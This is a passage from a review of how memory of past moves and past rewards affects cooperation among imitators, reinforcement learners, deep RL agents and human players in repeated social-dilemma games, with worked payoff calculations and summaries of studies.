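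The simulations had the same asymmetry. A defector inside a cooperative cluster earns a lot at first, but its payoff falls as its neighbours start defecting too, while cooperators inside a cluster keep earning. Danku and colleagues found that a long memory greatly slowed the spread of defection and only mildly slowed the growth of cooperative clusters. Players who had recently switched to cooperation formed a layer around those who had cooperated for longer and shielded them from defectors.

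Memory promotes cooperation in this model, even though it can mislead players about which strategy earns more. A player's average payoff includes what it earned with earlier strategies. If a player has just switched from cooperation to defection, its average still benefits from its earnings as a cooperator, and a neighbour may copy its defection because of them.

In the second version, players sometimes use a single payoff from τ rounds ago in place of the current one. At T = 1.3 and S = −0.4, everyone ended up defecting with τ = 1 and cooperating with τ = 3. Across all the games tested, cooperation was highest at an intermediate delay, with more at τ = 3 than at τ = 1 or τ = 50. Danku and colleagues assumed that players are less likely to use an older payoff, with a probability of 87% for τ = 3 and 10% for τ = 50. At long delays, players therefore mostly ignore the past, which by itself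 would make cooperation fall, so the result doesn't mean that people should forget what happened 50 rounds ago.

### One remembered payoff or all of them

On the lattice, payoffs depend only on what a player and its four neighbours do. In a large population where players meet at random, a payoff also depends on who the last partner was and how that partner happened to respond. Glynatsi and colleagues studied how many payoffs imitators need to judge strategies in such populations.

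Their players meet in pairs for repeated donation games that continue after each round with probability δ. Like Wolfe and Plotkin's players, they use reactive strategies with reciprocity p and forgiveness q. With perfect memory, the learner and the role model compare their exact average payoffs over all rounds and co-players. With limited memory, each counts only its payoff in the last round of its last game. The players' memory of moves is the same in both cases.

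Suppose everyone plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives a defection with probability q. Now one player in a large population starts defecting in every round. The others earn b − c per round. The defector receives b in the first round and in a fraction q of later rounds. With the usual weighting of rounds, in which the first has weight 1 − δ, the defector averages (1 − δ + δq)b. With perfect memory, players have no reason to copy it if

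b − c > (1 − δ + δq)b, or q < 1 − c/(δb).

With one remembered payoff, it matters how often the defector looks better, but not by how much. The cooperators' last payoff is b − c. The defector's last payoff is b with probability 1 − δ + δq, which beats b − c, and otherwise it is 0. If learners always favour the higher payoff, cooperation is stable when the defector looks better less than half the time:

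1 − δ + δq < 1/2, or q < 1 − 1/(2δ).

For example, let b = 10, c = 1 and q = 0.7, in a game that almost always continues. The defector averages 7, less than the cooperators' 9. But its last payoff is 10 in 70% of comparisons, so the others would copy it. Cooperators that remember only the last payoff can't resist defectors if they forgive more than half of all defections, however large the benefit of cooperation. The game must also last more than two rounds on average, since otherwise even q = 0 is too high.

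The same reasoning works for longer memories. With two remembered payoffs and b > 2c, the defector looks better only if it received b both times, which happens with probability q². The condition is therefore q < √½, or about 0.71, as Glynatsi and colleagues also found. The table also covers three remembered payoffs and a smaller benefit, for games that almost always continue.

| Benefit | 1 payoff | 2 payoffs | 3 payoffs | All payoffs |
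|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.5c | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| b = 3c | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| b = 10c | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

If players remember even a few payoffs, the limit on how forgiving they can be without defection spreading is close to its value under perfect memory. Perfect memory doesn't always allow more forgiveness, though. If b is less than 2c, players who remember only one payoff can be more forgiving, because they underestimate how much the defector earns on average.

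These limits describe whether cooperation can last once everyone cooperates. To find out how often it evolves, Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with rare mutations, β = 1 and δ = 0.999. The average cooperation rates were as follows.

| Reward memory | b = 3c | b = 10c |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs | 52% | 98% |
| Last payoff only | 37% | 51% |

The populations moved in cycles. Strategies close to tit-for-tat replaced general defection, chance made the players more forgiving, and defectors returned once the players forgave too much. With b = 10c, it took an average of 159 mutants before one displaced the defectors under perfect memory, compared with 798 when players remembered only one payoff. Cooperative populations also lasted longer under perfect memory.

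A rough calculation helps explain why defectors are so hard to displace. Suppose two tit-for-tat players appear among 98 defectors, with b = 10 and c = 1. Each plays one of its 99 games against the other, earning 9 per round, and earns almost nothing in the rest. Its exact average payoff is about 0.09 higher than a defector's, so a defector comparing exact averages copies it with probability 52.3%. With one remembered payoff, the defector sees a 9 in one comparison out of 99 and almost certainly copies. In the others it sees a tie, so the overall probability is only 50.5%. A rare but large payoff loses most of its influence because it cannot raise the probability of copying above 100%.

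For the same reason, the effect of reward memory depends on selection strength, β. When β is very small, the probability of copying rises almost in proportion to the payoff difference, so lucky and unlucky rounds cancel out and both kinds of memory give similar results. Raising β increased cooperation under perfect memory and reduced it when players remembered one payoff. With one remembered payoff, the cooperation rate also stayed near 50% for any benefit b of at least 5c.

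Cooperation came close to its level under perfect memory when players remembered slightly more than one payoff: the last two rounds with one co-player, the last round with each of two co-players, or the average payoff from a single game. Perfect memory also led to more cooperation than remembering a single payoff when strategies could respond to the player's own last move, when mutations were common, and in the snowdrift game, a form of Chicken.

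Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that imitators may need very few partners to judge a strategy. Each player chose 1 to 100 partners before comparing payoffs, and the number made no noticeable difference. Populations of 1,000 players reached the highest possible payoff in all the Prisoner's Dilemmas tested. Nowak describes the players' payoff information as very limited, but every payoff was an average over an endlessly repeated game, which gives much more information than a single round. In Glynatsi and colleagues' model, the average payoff from one game gives the same limit on forgiveness as perfect memory.

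Population size had a much larger effect than the number of partners. In a donation game with a cost of about 95% of the benefit, median cooperation was 54% in populations of 100 and 97% in populations of 1,000. These results required fairly frequent mutations that often produced extreme strategies, such as nearly always cooperating after a given outcome. Glynatsi and colleagues' main simulations had neither large populations nor such mutations, so their cooperation rates may be a poor indication of the most cooperation reciprocity can achieve.

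### Longer memories of moves

Reciprocity requires at least some memory of past moves. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* reports that people in the laboratory eventually cooperated only about 10% of the time without any memory of moves, and more than 50% of the time with a short memory of them. Remembering more than one round is less obviously helpful, because a player gains no direct advantage from remembering more than its opponent does. If the opponent responds only to the last round, a strategy that also uses only the last round can do just as well against it.

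A longer memory can still help a population by increasing the number of strategies that sustain cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, analysed this for public goods games in which each contributor gives up C to create a benefit B that all n group members share equally. A strategy can depend on how often the player and the others contributed over the last m rounds. They call a cooperative strategy robust if no non-cooperative mutant can invade a population using it, and define robust defecting strategies in the same way. Because populations drift between strategies, the share of strategies that are robust largely determines how much time populations spend cooperating.

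In two-player games, lengthening the memory m raised the number of robust cooperative strategies relative to robust defecting ones. Stewart and Plotkin's explanation is that a long memory helps players punish rare deviations from what everyone else does. A rare defector loses the benefits of cooperation when punished, while punishment changes little for a rare cooperator in a population of defectors, since the others were going to defect anyway.

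Larger groups, by contrast, made robust cooperation rarer, partly because a contribution returns only B/n to the contributor. With C = 1 and B = 1.2, a contributor loses a net 0.4 in a group of two and 0.88 in a group of ten. Increasing the group size in this model therefore also makes the dilemma harsher, which wouldn't happen if the return to the contributor didn't depend on group size.

Stewart and Plotkin then let memory length evolve in populations of ten, starting from one round. In two-player games, memories grew longer, cooperators replaced defectors and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation. Longer memories spread in the two-player games because strategies with longer memories were better at invading populations that weren't robust. Memory still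 grew when it carried a penalty, but only to an intermediate length.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* gives exact conditions for the strategies that Stewart and Plotkin counted, when two players respond only to each other's last n moves. Glynatsi, Akin, Nowak and Hilbe call a strategy a "partner" if it never defects first and the best reply to it is to cooperate fully. With n = 1 in the donation game, a partner must again have q ≤ 1 − c/b.

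With n = 2, a partner must also deter a player who alternates between cooperation and defection. Over two rounds, the alternating player pays c once, and in each round it receives b with a probability that depends on the order of its last two moves. If the probabilities for the two orders add up to s, its expected payoff over the two rounds is sb − c, compared with 2(b − c) for full cooperation. Alternating gives no advantage if the average of the two probabilities is at most 1 − c/(2b).

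For strategies that only count defections, the rule is simple for any n. After k defections in the last n rounds, a partner may cooperate with a probability of at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b).

With b = 2c and n = 4, these limits are 100%, 87.5%, 75%, 62.5% and 50% for zero to four remembered defections. One defection lowers the limit by c/(nb) and stays in memory for n rounds. The defector must therefore lose at least n × c/(nb) × b = c in total, which is the amount it saved by defecting. A longer memory lets players spread the same minimum total punishment over more rounds.

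In simulations where strategies remembered one, two or three rounds, longer memory increased cooperation, but much less so when strategies could only count defections. The order of moves therefore mattered, although the condition for two rounds restricts only the average of the two mixed cases. Strategies that evolved with two-round memory punished a defection in the last round more than an older one. Mutations never produced strategies that cooperate with complete certainty, and among slightly imperfect partners, strategies that punished immediately resisted invasion better.

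A second remembered round can also help players forgive. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners against well-known strategies and obtained a strategy with two rounds of memory. It mostly copies the other player's last move, but it cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection. It also does not retaliate for a defection in the first round if it cooperated in that round. If two players use this strategy and both start by defecting, they cooperate from the third round on, while two tit-for-tat players would defect forever.

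Su and colleagues added this strategy to an imitating population of several thousand players with 15 other strategies. It took over, and the average payoff rose from 2.900 to 2.938, where full cooperation would pay 3. The gain was small because generous tit-for-tat had already brought the population close to the maximum. In a population of about 50 without generous tit-for-tat, the payoff rose from 1.78 to 2.94. However, two players who follow the rules above would still take turns retaliating if one defected by mistake in the middle of a game, as two tit-for-tat players would.

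*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) discusses "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with each other but never let a co-player earn more than they do. A strategy needs more than one round of memory to do both.

### When short memories do better

In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) calculated how large b/c must be for cooperation to exceed 50% on a network. For a network where one-round games would require b/c = 10, their formulas give 3.4 if players respond to the other's last move in an endless, error-free game, and 1.9 if they also respond to their own last move. Remembering two or three rounds helped further in long games. When games were likely to end soon, shorter memories worked better because there was little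 history to use.

Errors weakened the benefit of repetition. For players who responded to the other's last move by a fixed rule, any error removed the advantage and returned the requirement to 10. When errors were frequent or games short, strategies that depended only on the other player's last move did better than those that also depended on the player's own. These results assume weak selection, so they probably wouldn't change much if players compared single payoffs instead of averages.

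Even when long move memories benefit everyone, a player may do better with a short one. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) compares reactive and memory-one players with unconditional players, who have no move memory. At each step, one player tries a random new strategy of its own type and compares what the old and new strategies earn against its current opponent. The players don't see anyone else's payoff, so they resemble payoff-based learners more than imitators do. But they compare exact long-run average payoffs, so their reward memory is perfect.

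With b = 1, c = 0.6 and β = 10, the average payoffs were as follows.

| Payoff to a player who is... | against a memory-one player | against a reactive player |
|---|---|---|
| memory-one | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| reactive | 0.184 | 0.140 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which remembering more corresponds to cooperating. Two memory-one players earn more than two reactive players, but a player earns more by being reactive against any opponent. When Schmid and colleagues let the more successful kinds spread, reactive players took over from any initial mixture of all three kinds, and everyone ended up earning less. Lipowski's model of players who respond to past cooperation had a similar conflict, since the player with the shorter memory eventually earned more than its partner.

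The reason here is how players find new strategies. A random memory-one strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, which tend to average out to a moderate rate. A random unconditional strategy has only one, so it is more likely to come close to always defecting. Where cooperation is hard to sustain, the player who finds defection first has the advantage. Making extreme strategies more common for everyone changed the results only slightly, so this may not be the whole explanation.

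Strong selection and a low cost of cooperation favoured longer memory. At β = 1,000 and c = 0.1, memory-one players did best by every measure, while at β = 1 unconditional players beat each of the other two kinds at every cost tested. Schmid and colleagues found much the same conflict between players with one and two rounds of memory.

Stewart and Plotkin's results look different from those of Schmid and colleagues because Stewart and Plotkin let memory and strategies evolve together. In their model, a player with a longer memory succeeds if its strategy can invade the current population. In Schmid and colleagues' model, players with fixed memories first adapt to each other for a long time, and only their average success determines which memory spreads. Whether longer memory evolves can therefore depend on how quickly memory changes compared with behaviour.

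Reinforcement learners may need to remember their own moves to benefit from a longer memory. Wang, Li and Ma (2026), in the journal *Chaos*, studied players who learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Longer memory increased cooperation among players who remembered both players' moves, but lowered it among those who remembered only the other player's. Counting the other player's cooperative moves, ignoring their order, reduced this decline.

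Longer records give a reinforcement learner more situations to learn about, as extra neighbours did on Ku and colleagues' grid. Three rounds of the other player's moves can produce 8 different records but only 4 different counts, which may be why counting helped. But the number of records can't explain the whole pattern, since a player who remembers both players' moves faces 64 records and still benefited. A more likely explanation is that win-stay, lose-shift requires a player to know its own last move, as in the comparison of Ding and Ku's Q-learners. Imitators can copy a complete strategy without trying out a response to every record, which may be why longer records of the other's moves helped them but hurt Wang and colleagues' learners.

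### Why one kind of memory can't replace the other

Reward memory helps players find out which strategy earns more, while move memory can change which strategy earns more. Without move memory, judging payoffs accurately favours defection in a well-mixed population. Suppose a fraction x of players always cooperate and the rest always defect, and two players with different strategies compare their last payoffs in the donation game. The cooperator is ahead only if its own partner cooperated and the defector's partner didn't, which has probability x(1 − x) and so never happens more than 25% of the time. A long reward memory makes these misleading comparisons, which favour cooperation, very rare, because the defector's average payoff is higher by c.

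When players remember moves, they can retaliate, so defecting earns less than cooperating in the long run. A single payoff can obscure this, because a defector who has just been forgiven looks successful. Averaging over more rounds includes the payoffs lost to retaliation, so judging strategies more accurately now favours cooperation. Q-learners followed a similar pattern. Mintz and Fu's learners could not respond to past moves and contributed more with a short reward memory, while Ding's pairs could respond to them and cooperated more with a long one.

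On Danku and colleagues' lattice, clusters have some of the same effect as retaliation. Nobody is punishing defectors, but they lose their advantage when their neighbours also start defecting. Their payoffs are misleading because they are temporary, not because of a chance meeting with a generous partner, but in both cases averaging over a longer period reveals the later loss.

How often players can forgive a constant defector depends on whether they compare single payoffs or averages, not on how many moves they remember. If they compare single payoffs, cooperation can survive only if they forgive such an opponent less than half the time. If they compare averages, the limit is 1 − c/b. The number of moves remembered doesn't change either limit because, in a long game, a constant defector soon fills its partner's whole record with defections, whether that record covers one round or ten. Remembering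 more moves lets players forgive a single lapse more readily than constant defection, but it doesn't help them notice that the constant defector is earning less than they are.

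## Deep reinforcement learning experiments that change how agents use past rewards

Most of the Q-learners described so far keep a table with a separate estimate for every situation, which works only when there are few situations. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in a description of the situation, such as a game screen or a long list of past moves, and outputs a value or a probability for each action. Training it on one situation also changes its output in similar ones, so the agent can handle situations it has never seen. This allows agents to play richer games, where cooperating is often a way of playing, such as leaving another player's coins alone, rather than a single move.

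Memory is harder to locate in deep reinforcement learning agents. All of an agent's past training affects its network's weights. Many agents also train repeatedly on past experiences stored in a replay buffer, so a payoff from thousands of rounds ago can affect learning as much as the latest one. Memory of past moves depends on what the network receives as input. A network that receives only the current screen has no such memory, while a recurrent network passes information from one step to the next and can learn what to keep.

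### Memory makes cooperation possible, not likely

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents on a game called Coins. The agents move around a board of 25 squares and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points when the other picks up a coin of its colour. Agents trained on their own rewards learned to pick up every coin and earned about 2 points each per game. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards left each other's coins alone and earned 68.

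These agents saw only the current board, which doesn't show who took which coin earlier. They could not reward a partner for leaving their coins alone or punish it for taking them, so cooperation between selfish agents could not last. Such cooperation therefore requires memory, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when agents have memory.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested learners that remembered only the previous round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each game started as if both players had just cooperated and lasted 20 rounds on average. The learners could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in a single round.

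However, the payoffs were harsh. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, mutual defection gave 0, exploiting a cooperator gave w, and being exploited gave −1.5w. With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift can sustain itself if w is below 1.95. But by Meylahn and Schäfer's rule of thumb for Q-learners, cooperation should predominate only if γ exceeds 2.5w − 1, which is impossible for any w above 1. The agents in this experiment used policy gradient instead, which directly raises the probability of actions that brought high rewards. Still, the rule suggests that the size of the exploited player's loss contributed a lot to the failure, and gentler payoffs might have given a different result.

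Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution was an agent with two ready-made policies, one cooperative and one selfish. The agent estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. Once the total is too high, it plays selfishly long enough to cancel the gain. When two of these agents played Coins together, they earned 63 each. A selfish learner trained against one of them learned to cooperate, while a learner trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. Without such a partner, the original problem remains, as it did for Wolfe and Plotkin's isolated pairs of gradient learners.

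### Cooperating as long as rewards stay high

An agent of this kind must see its partner's actions and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, tried a rule that requires neither. The agent has the same two kinds of policy, but it cooperates whenever its own average reward so far exceeds a threshold

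(1 − λ)ρ_CC + λρ_CD,

and otherwise plays selfishly. Here ρ_CC is its average reward from mutual cooperation, ρ_CD is its average reward from cooperating with a defector, and λ is a slack between 0 and 1. The agent treats its payoffs as a sign of how its partner behaves, so its reward memory does the work of a move memory.

They proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting point. If the partner always cooperates, both players eventually earn the rewards of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

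The guarantees still allow a partner to gain by defecting occasionally, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 8, 5, 2 and 0. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 4.5. A partner that defects in just under one round in ten keeps the agent's average above 4.5, so the agent goes on cooperating and the partner earns almost 5.3 per round instead of 5. The agent also reacts more slowly the longer it has played, because every past reward counts equally. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, it takes 12 defections in a row to push the average below the threshold, and after 1,000 rounds it takes 112. A running average with a learning rate of 0.01 would always take 11 defections to fall below the threshold.

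Two such agents can also get stuck defecting. If both averages fall below 4.5, both agents defect and earn 2, so their averages never recover. In the recovery that Peysakhovich and Lerer describe, the partner must cooperate while the agent is still defecting, which they call "giving flowers to apologize", but a second agent following the same rule won't do this.

The rule worked well in Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments when rewards were informative. In Fishery, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 but grow as they swim across and are worth 3 on the other side, so an agent cooperates by letting young fish pass. The researchers set the threshold for each moment of the game by simulating games with cooperative and selfish partners, using the lowest tenth of the cooperative results to allow for bad luck. The agents kept cooperating with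 cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

They then compared the rule with the earlier agent in a version of the video game Pong, in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. In a "risky" variant, the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same. Games lasted 1,000 time steps.

| Agent | Result against a defector, compared with defecting itself | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
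|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong: reward threshold | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard Pong: estimated gains | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong: reward threshold | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong: estimated gains | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky variant, agents gained by defecting against the reward-threshold agent. The scores imply that a defector makes about 12 points per game against an unconditional cooperator. With a 10% chance of a loss from each defection, the cooperator would lose nothing in 28% of games, and its rewards in those games would not reveal the defection. The earlier agent judges each action by its expected loss, which is the same in the variant. A longer game would help the threshold rule, but a longer memory could not, because the agent already remembers every reward from the game.

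### Learning from averaged payoffs on a lattice

The networks in those experiments had finished learning before the games began. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng studied agents that average past payoffs while they learn. They placed 900 agents on a square lattice and gave each two Q-networks. One decides which of the four neighbours to play with, and the other chooses a single move, cooperation or defection, to use with all of them. Two neighbours play only if both agree. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, a defector gets b against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0.

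The agents learn from a weighted average of current and past payoffs, calculated with the formula from Danku and colleagues' model of imitators. Ren and Zeng compared three weights on the past, which they describe as memories of one, two and four rounds. The table shows the share of neighbouring pairs in which both agents cooperated after training.

| Memory | b = 1.20 | b = 1.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 52% | 13% |
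| 2 rounds | 87% | 61% |
| 4 rounds | 98% | 97% |

Agents with longer memory cooperated much more, but the experiment can't show whether memory of rewards or memory of moves was responsible, because the same setting controlled both the reward memory and how many rounds of moves the networks received as input. The length of the reward memory is also uncertain. At the highest weight, the paper's cutoff formula would include nine or ten past rounds, not four. All the agents, including those with the shortest memory, also trained on a replay buffer of up to 10,000 past experiences.

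Choosing partners mattered more when the temptation to defect, b, was stronger. With four rounds of memory and b = 1.2, cooperation reached 98% when agents could choose their neighbours and 18% when they couldn't. At b = 1.1, it was at least 99% either way. A cooperator gets 0 whether it plays a defector or refuses to, but refusing denies the defector a payoff of b.

The training signal also favours cooperation independently of memory. Ren and Zeng adjusted each agent's averaged payoff by comparing it with what the opposite move earned across the population, and gave more weight to whichever move more neighbours were making. Suppose everyone cooperates and b = 1.2. An agent that plays with all four neighbours earns 4 by cooperating and 4.8 by defecting. If these payoffs are steady, the formula turns them into 4 and −2.24, so an agent among cooperators no longer has an incentive to defect.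 Training agents only on their own averaged payoffs would be a better test of reward memory.

### Giving bad payoffs less weight

A hysteretic learner updates its estimate at rate α when a payoff is better than the estimate and at a smaller rate when it is worse, whereas averaging treats good and bad payoffs alike. Researchers developed this rule for common-reward tasks, in which all agents receive the same payoff, so none gains by defecting. Even without a reason to defect, an agent can fail in such a task if it lowers its estimate of a good action because of its partner's mistakes.

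Suppose two agents each get 5 if both choose A, 0 if only one does, and 2 if both choose B. While they are exploring, an agent's partner chooses A in only 10% of rounds. The table shows where the agent's estimates settle on average in this task and in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that cooperates 10% of the time.

| Action | Equal learning rates | Bad payoffs at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
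| Common reward: A | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Common reward: B | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | 2.6 | 5.2 |

In the common-reward task, ignoring most of the bad payoffs makes A look better. Two agents that learn this way both choose A and get 5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same optimism raises the estimate for defection even more, because the highest payoff comes from exploiting a cooperator. In the public goods game, it raises both estimates equally and leaves the advantage of keeping at 0.6. Hysteretic learning corrects an error about what an action can achieve, but that error doesn't cause defection in these dilemmas.

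Optimism can also mislead a learner when payoffs are random. An action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing is worth 1 on average, but a learner with the rates above would value it at about 5. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that hysteretic learners misled by random rewards tend to drift towards poor policies. Lenient learning reduces this problem by making the optimism temporary. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the agent stores a "temperature" for each action in each situation. While the temperature is high, the agent is likely to ignore a disappointing payoff. Each update lowers the temperature, so the agent eventually learns from both good and bad payoffs.

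*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks, and *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) added both rules to a cognitive model of learning from experience. Both papers study cooperative tasks, so they give no evidence about agents that profit from each other's losses. Such agents can exploit a learner that adjusts slowly to bad payoffs. For example, suppose a learner values cooperating at 5 and defecting at 2, and its partner begins to defect in every round. With a learning rate of 0.1 for bad payoffs, the learner cooperates 9 more times before it switches. With a rate of 0.01, it cooperates 92 more times, and the partner earns 8 each time.

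The mood-based rule that maximises a group's total payoff has a similar weakness. Shah and Marden proved that a single player who adopts a different learning rule can exploit those who still follow the mood-based one, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some common-reward tasks also require a memory of moves. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, describes a task in which two agents have their own doors but share one key. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open, so whoever uses the key first must drop it for the other. Neither can see the other drop it. Every algorithm they tested opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, and telling the agents whether they held the key or had opened their door didn't help. When the agents also received their own last action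 as input, simple policy-gradient agents did far better than random, though their results varied widely. The more elaborate algorithms tested with this input still failed. The successful agents already had recurrent networks and a reward for success, but they needed a record of their own moves to connect the reward with dropping the key.

### Changing the reward

Two recent designs change what the agents try to maximise. In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) placed 40,000 agents on a lattice, where each takes part in five overlapping public goods games. An agent that contributes 1 to each game gives up 5 in total and gets r back from its own contributions, where r is the multiplier, so free-riding earns more if r is below 5. The agents share one network for choosing actions, and a second network evaluates the whole lattice during training. Yang and colleagues gave each agent a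 bonus of 0.75 for every contributor among itself and its four neighbours.

Yang and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each value of r. With the bonus, every run ended in full defection at r = 4.3 and in full cooperation at r = 4.4. Without it, agents defected below r = 5 and cooperated above. This comparison supports the claim that the bonus causes the change. It does so because it counts the agent's own contribution, so contributing earns more reward than free-riding whenever r + 0.75 exceeds 5, or r exceeds 4.25. The researchers say that the bonus leaves the original game structure unaltered, which is true of the game's payoffs, but the learners no longer face a dilemma once r exceeds 4.25, which is about where they start cooperating.

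The agents also escaped from a lattice full of defectors, a state that imitators cannot leave without mutations. At r = 4.7, all were cooperating within 90 steps, while at r = 4.1 none were. But these agents hadn't learned to defect. Only their starting moves were defections, and the untrained network chose the next moves roughly at random. Yang and colleagues report no run from this start without the bonus, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributed to the escape. Training the network until it defects and only then introducing the bonus would be a stronger test of lock-in.

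Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, let agents transfer rewards to one another. Their method, DRIVE, works as follows:

1. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current training period minus the reported reward.
3. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent.

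If one player in our Prisoner's Dilemma exploits the other throughout a period, the defector reports 8, the victim's average is 0, and the reply is −8. The defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 8. Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

The proof by Altmann and colleagues assumes that the victim's average reward has already fallen to its worst level. In a two-player game, the defector always ends up with the victim's average, so the penalty depends on the victim's reward memory. After a long period of mutual cooperation, that average is about 5, and a player that defects once receives almost exactly what it would have earned by cooperating. A shorter memory would increase the penalty for the first defection, but a single unlucky payoff could then trigger a large transfer, which is why they chose the average.

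Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with three other methods of changing rewards, with 20 runs per method, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and a harvesting game with 12 agents. With fixed rewards, DRIVE did about as well in Coins and harvesting as the best alternative, MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. DRIVE had an advantage when the experimenters rescaled the rewards during training. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a token worth 1 is just large enough to secure cooperation, so it becomes too small when the rewards double. DRIVE's transfers grow with the rewards. The results are therefore evidence of robustness to changing rewards more than of higher cooperation. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, because a defector that reports nothing keeps its full reward of 8, according to Altmann and colleagues' analysis.

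### Changing the training partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, varied whom the agents trained with, without changing their memory or rewards. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds and saw the whole history of the current game, including their own rewards. In half of the games the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it was a fixed strategy with a randomly drawn probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

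Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. When the researchers trained agents only against other learners, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when they kept the varied partners but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. All the agents could see the full history of moves, so seeing it was not enough to produce cooperation, and training also had to give them a reason to use it.

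Weis and colleagues explain the result in steps, and tested each step separately:

1. An agent trained against many fixed strategies learns to work out during a game how its partner plays, and adapts to it.
2. This makes the agent exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned extortion, which means steering the partner into cooperating more while taking the larger share of the rewards.
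3. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, through changes to their networks, from one game to the next.

Agents that know their partner's identity can skip the first step and immediately choose the best reply to a fixed strategy. They can treat other learners as a separate case, in which they learn to defect as usual.

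Earlier "learning-aware" methods produced similar pressure towards cooperation, but they needed a model of how the partner learns, or a strict division between fast and slow learners. Here each agent learns quickly within a game and slowly across games. The comparison with learners-only training is confounded for one of the two algorithms, because it also removed an initial phase of training on games between random strategies. The test with known partners doesn't have this problem. Both tests used only two players, so it is unclear whether the mechanism works in groups, where an agent that tries to steer one partner also affects everyone else.

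## Experiments with people playing for money in groups

When people play a public goods game for money, in the first round they typically contribute about half of what they have, and they contribute less as the game goes on. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) collected 237 such games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. The average contribution started at 49% and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round.

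Researchers disagree about why contributions fall. On one account, most people are conditional cooperators, who understand the game and will contribute if others do. They start out too optimistic, discover that some groupmates contribute less, and cut back. On the other, most people want to earn money but don't realise at first that contributing loses them money, and they learn this from their payoffs. In the terms used for artificial agents, conditional cooperators rely on move memory, while people who are learning from their payoffs rely on reward memory.

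We can't tell from the decline in contributions whether players are learning from their own payoffs or responding to their groupmates' contributions, because most experiments show them both. Payoff-based learners can also look like conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. If the others contribute a lot, a contributor earns a lot and tends to contribute again. The aspiration-based learners studied by Ezaki and colleagues can produce the pattern this way.

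### Hiding the game from its players

In 2013, Burton-Chellew and West separated the two explanations with a "black box". Participants decided how many virtual coins to put into a box, which returned some number of coins. The instructions described the box as a fixed mathematical function with a random component, but the participants were playing a public goods game with each other, and the apparent randomness came from their groupmates' contributions. Each player saw only their own input and payoff, so they could learn from experience but couldn't reciprocate or try to be fair.

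In the original experiment, 236 participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 40 coins per round. The groups changed at random after every round. Participants played the black box and one of two open versions. In the standard version they knew the rules and saw their groupmates' contributions, and in the enhanced version they also saw their groupmates' payoffs. When the multiplier was 1.6, contributions in the black box fell from 40–50% to about 15%, following almost the same path as in the standard version. Learning from payoffs is therefore enough to produce the usual decline, though players who know the rules might reduce their contributions for another reason.

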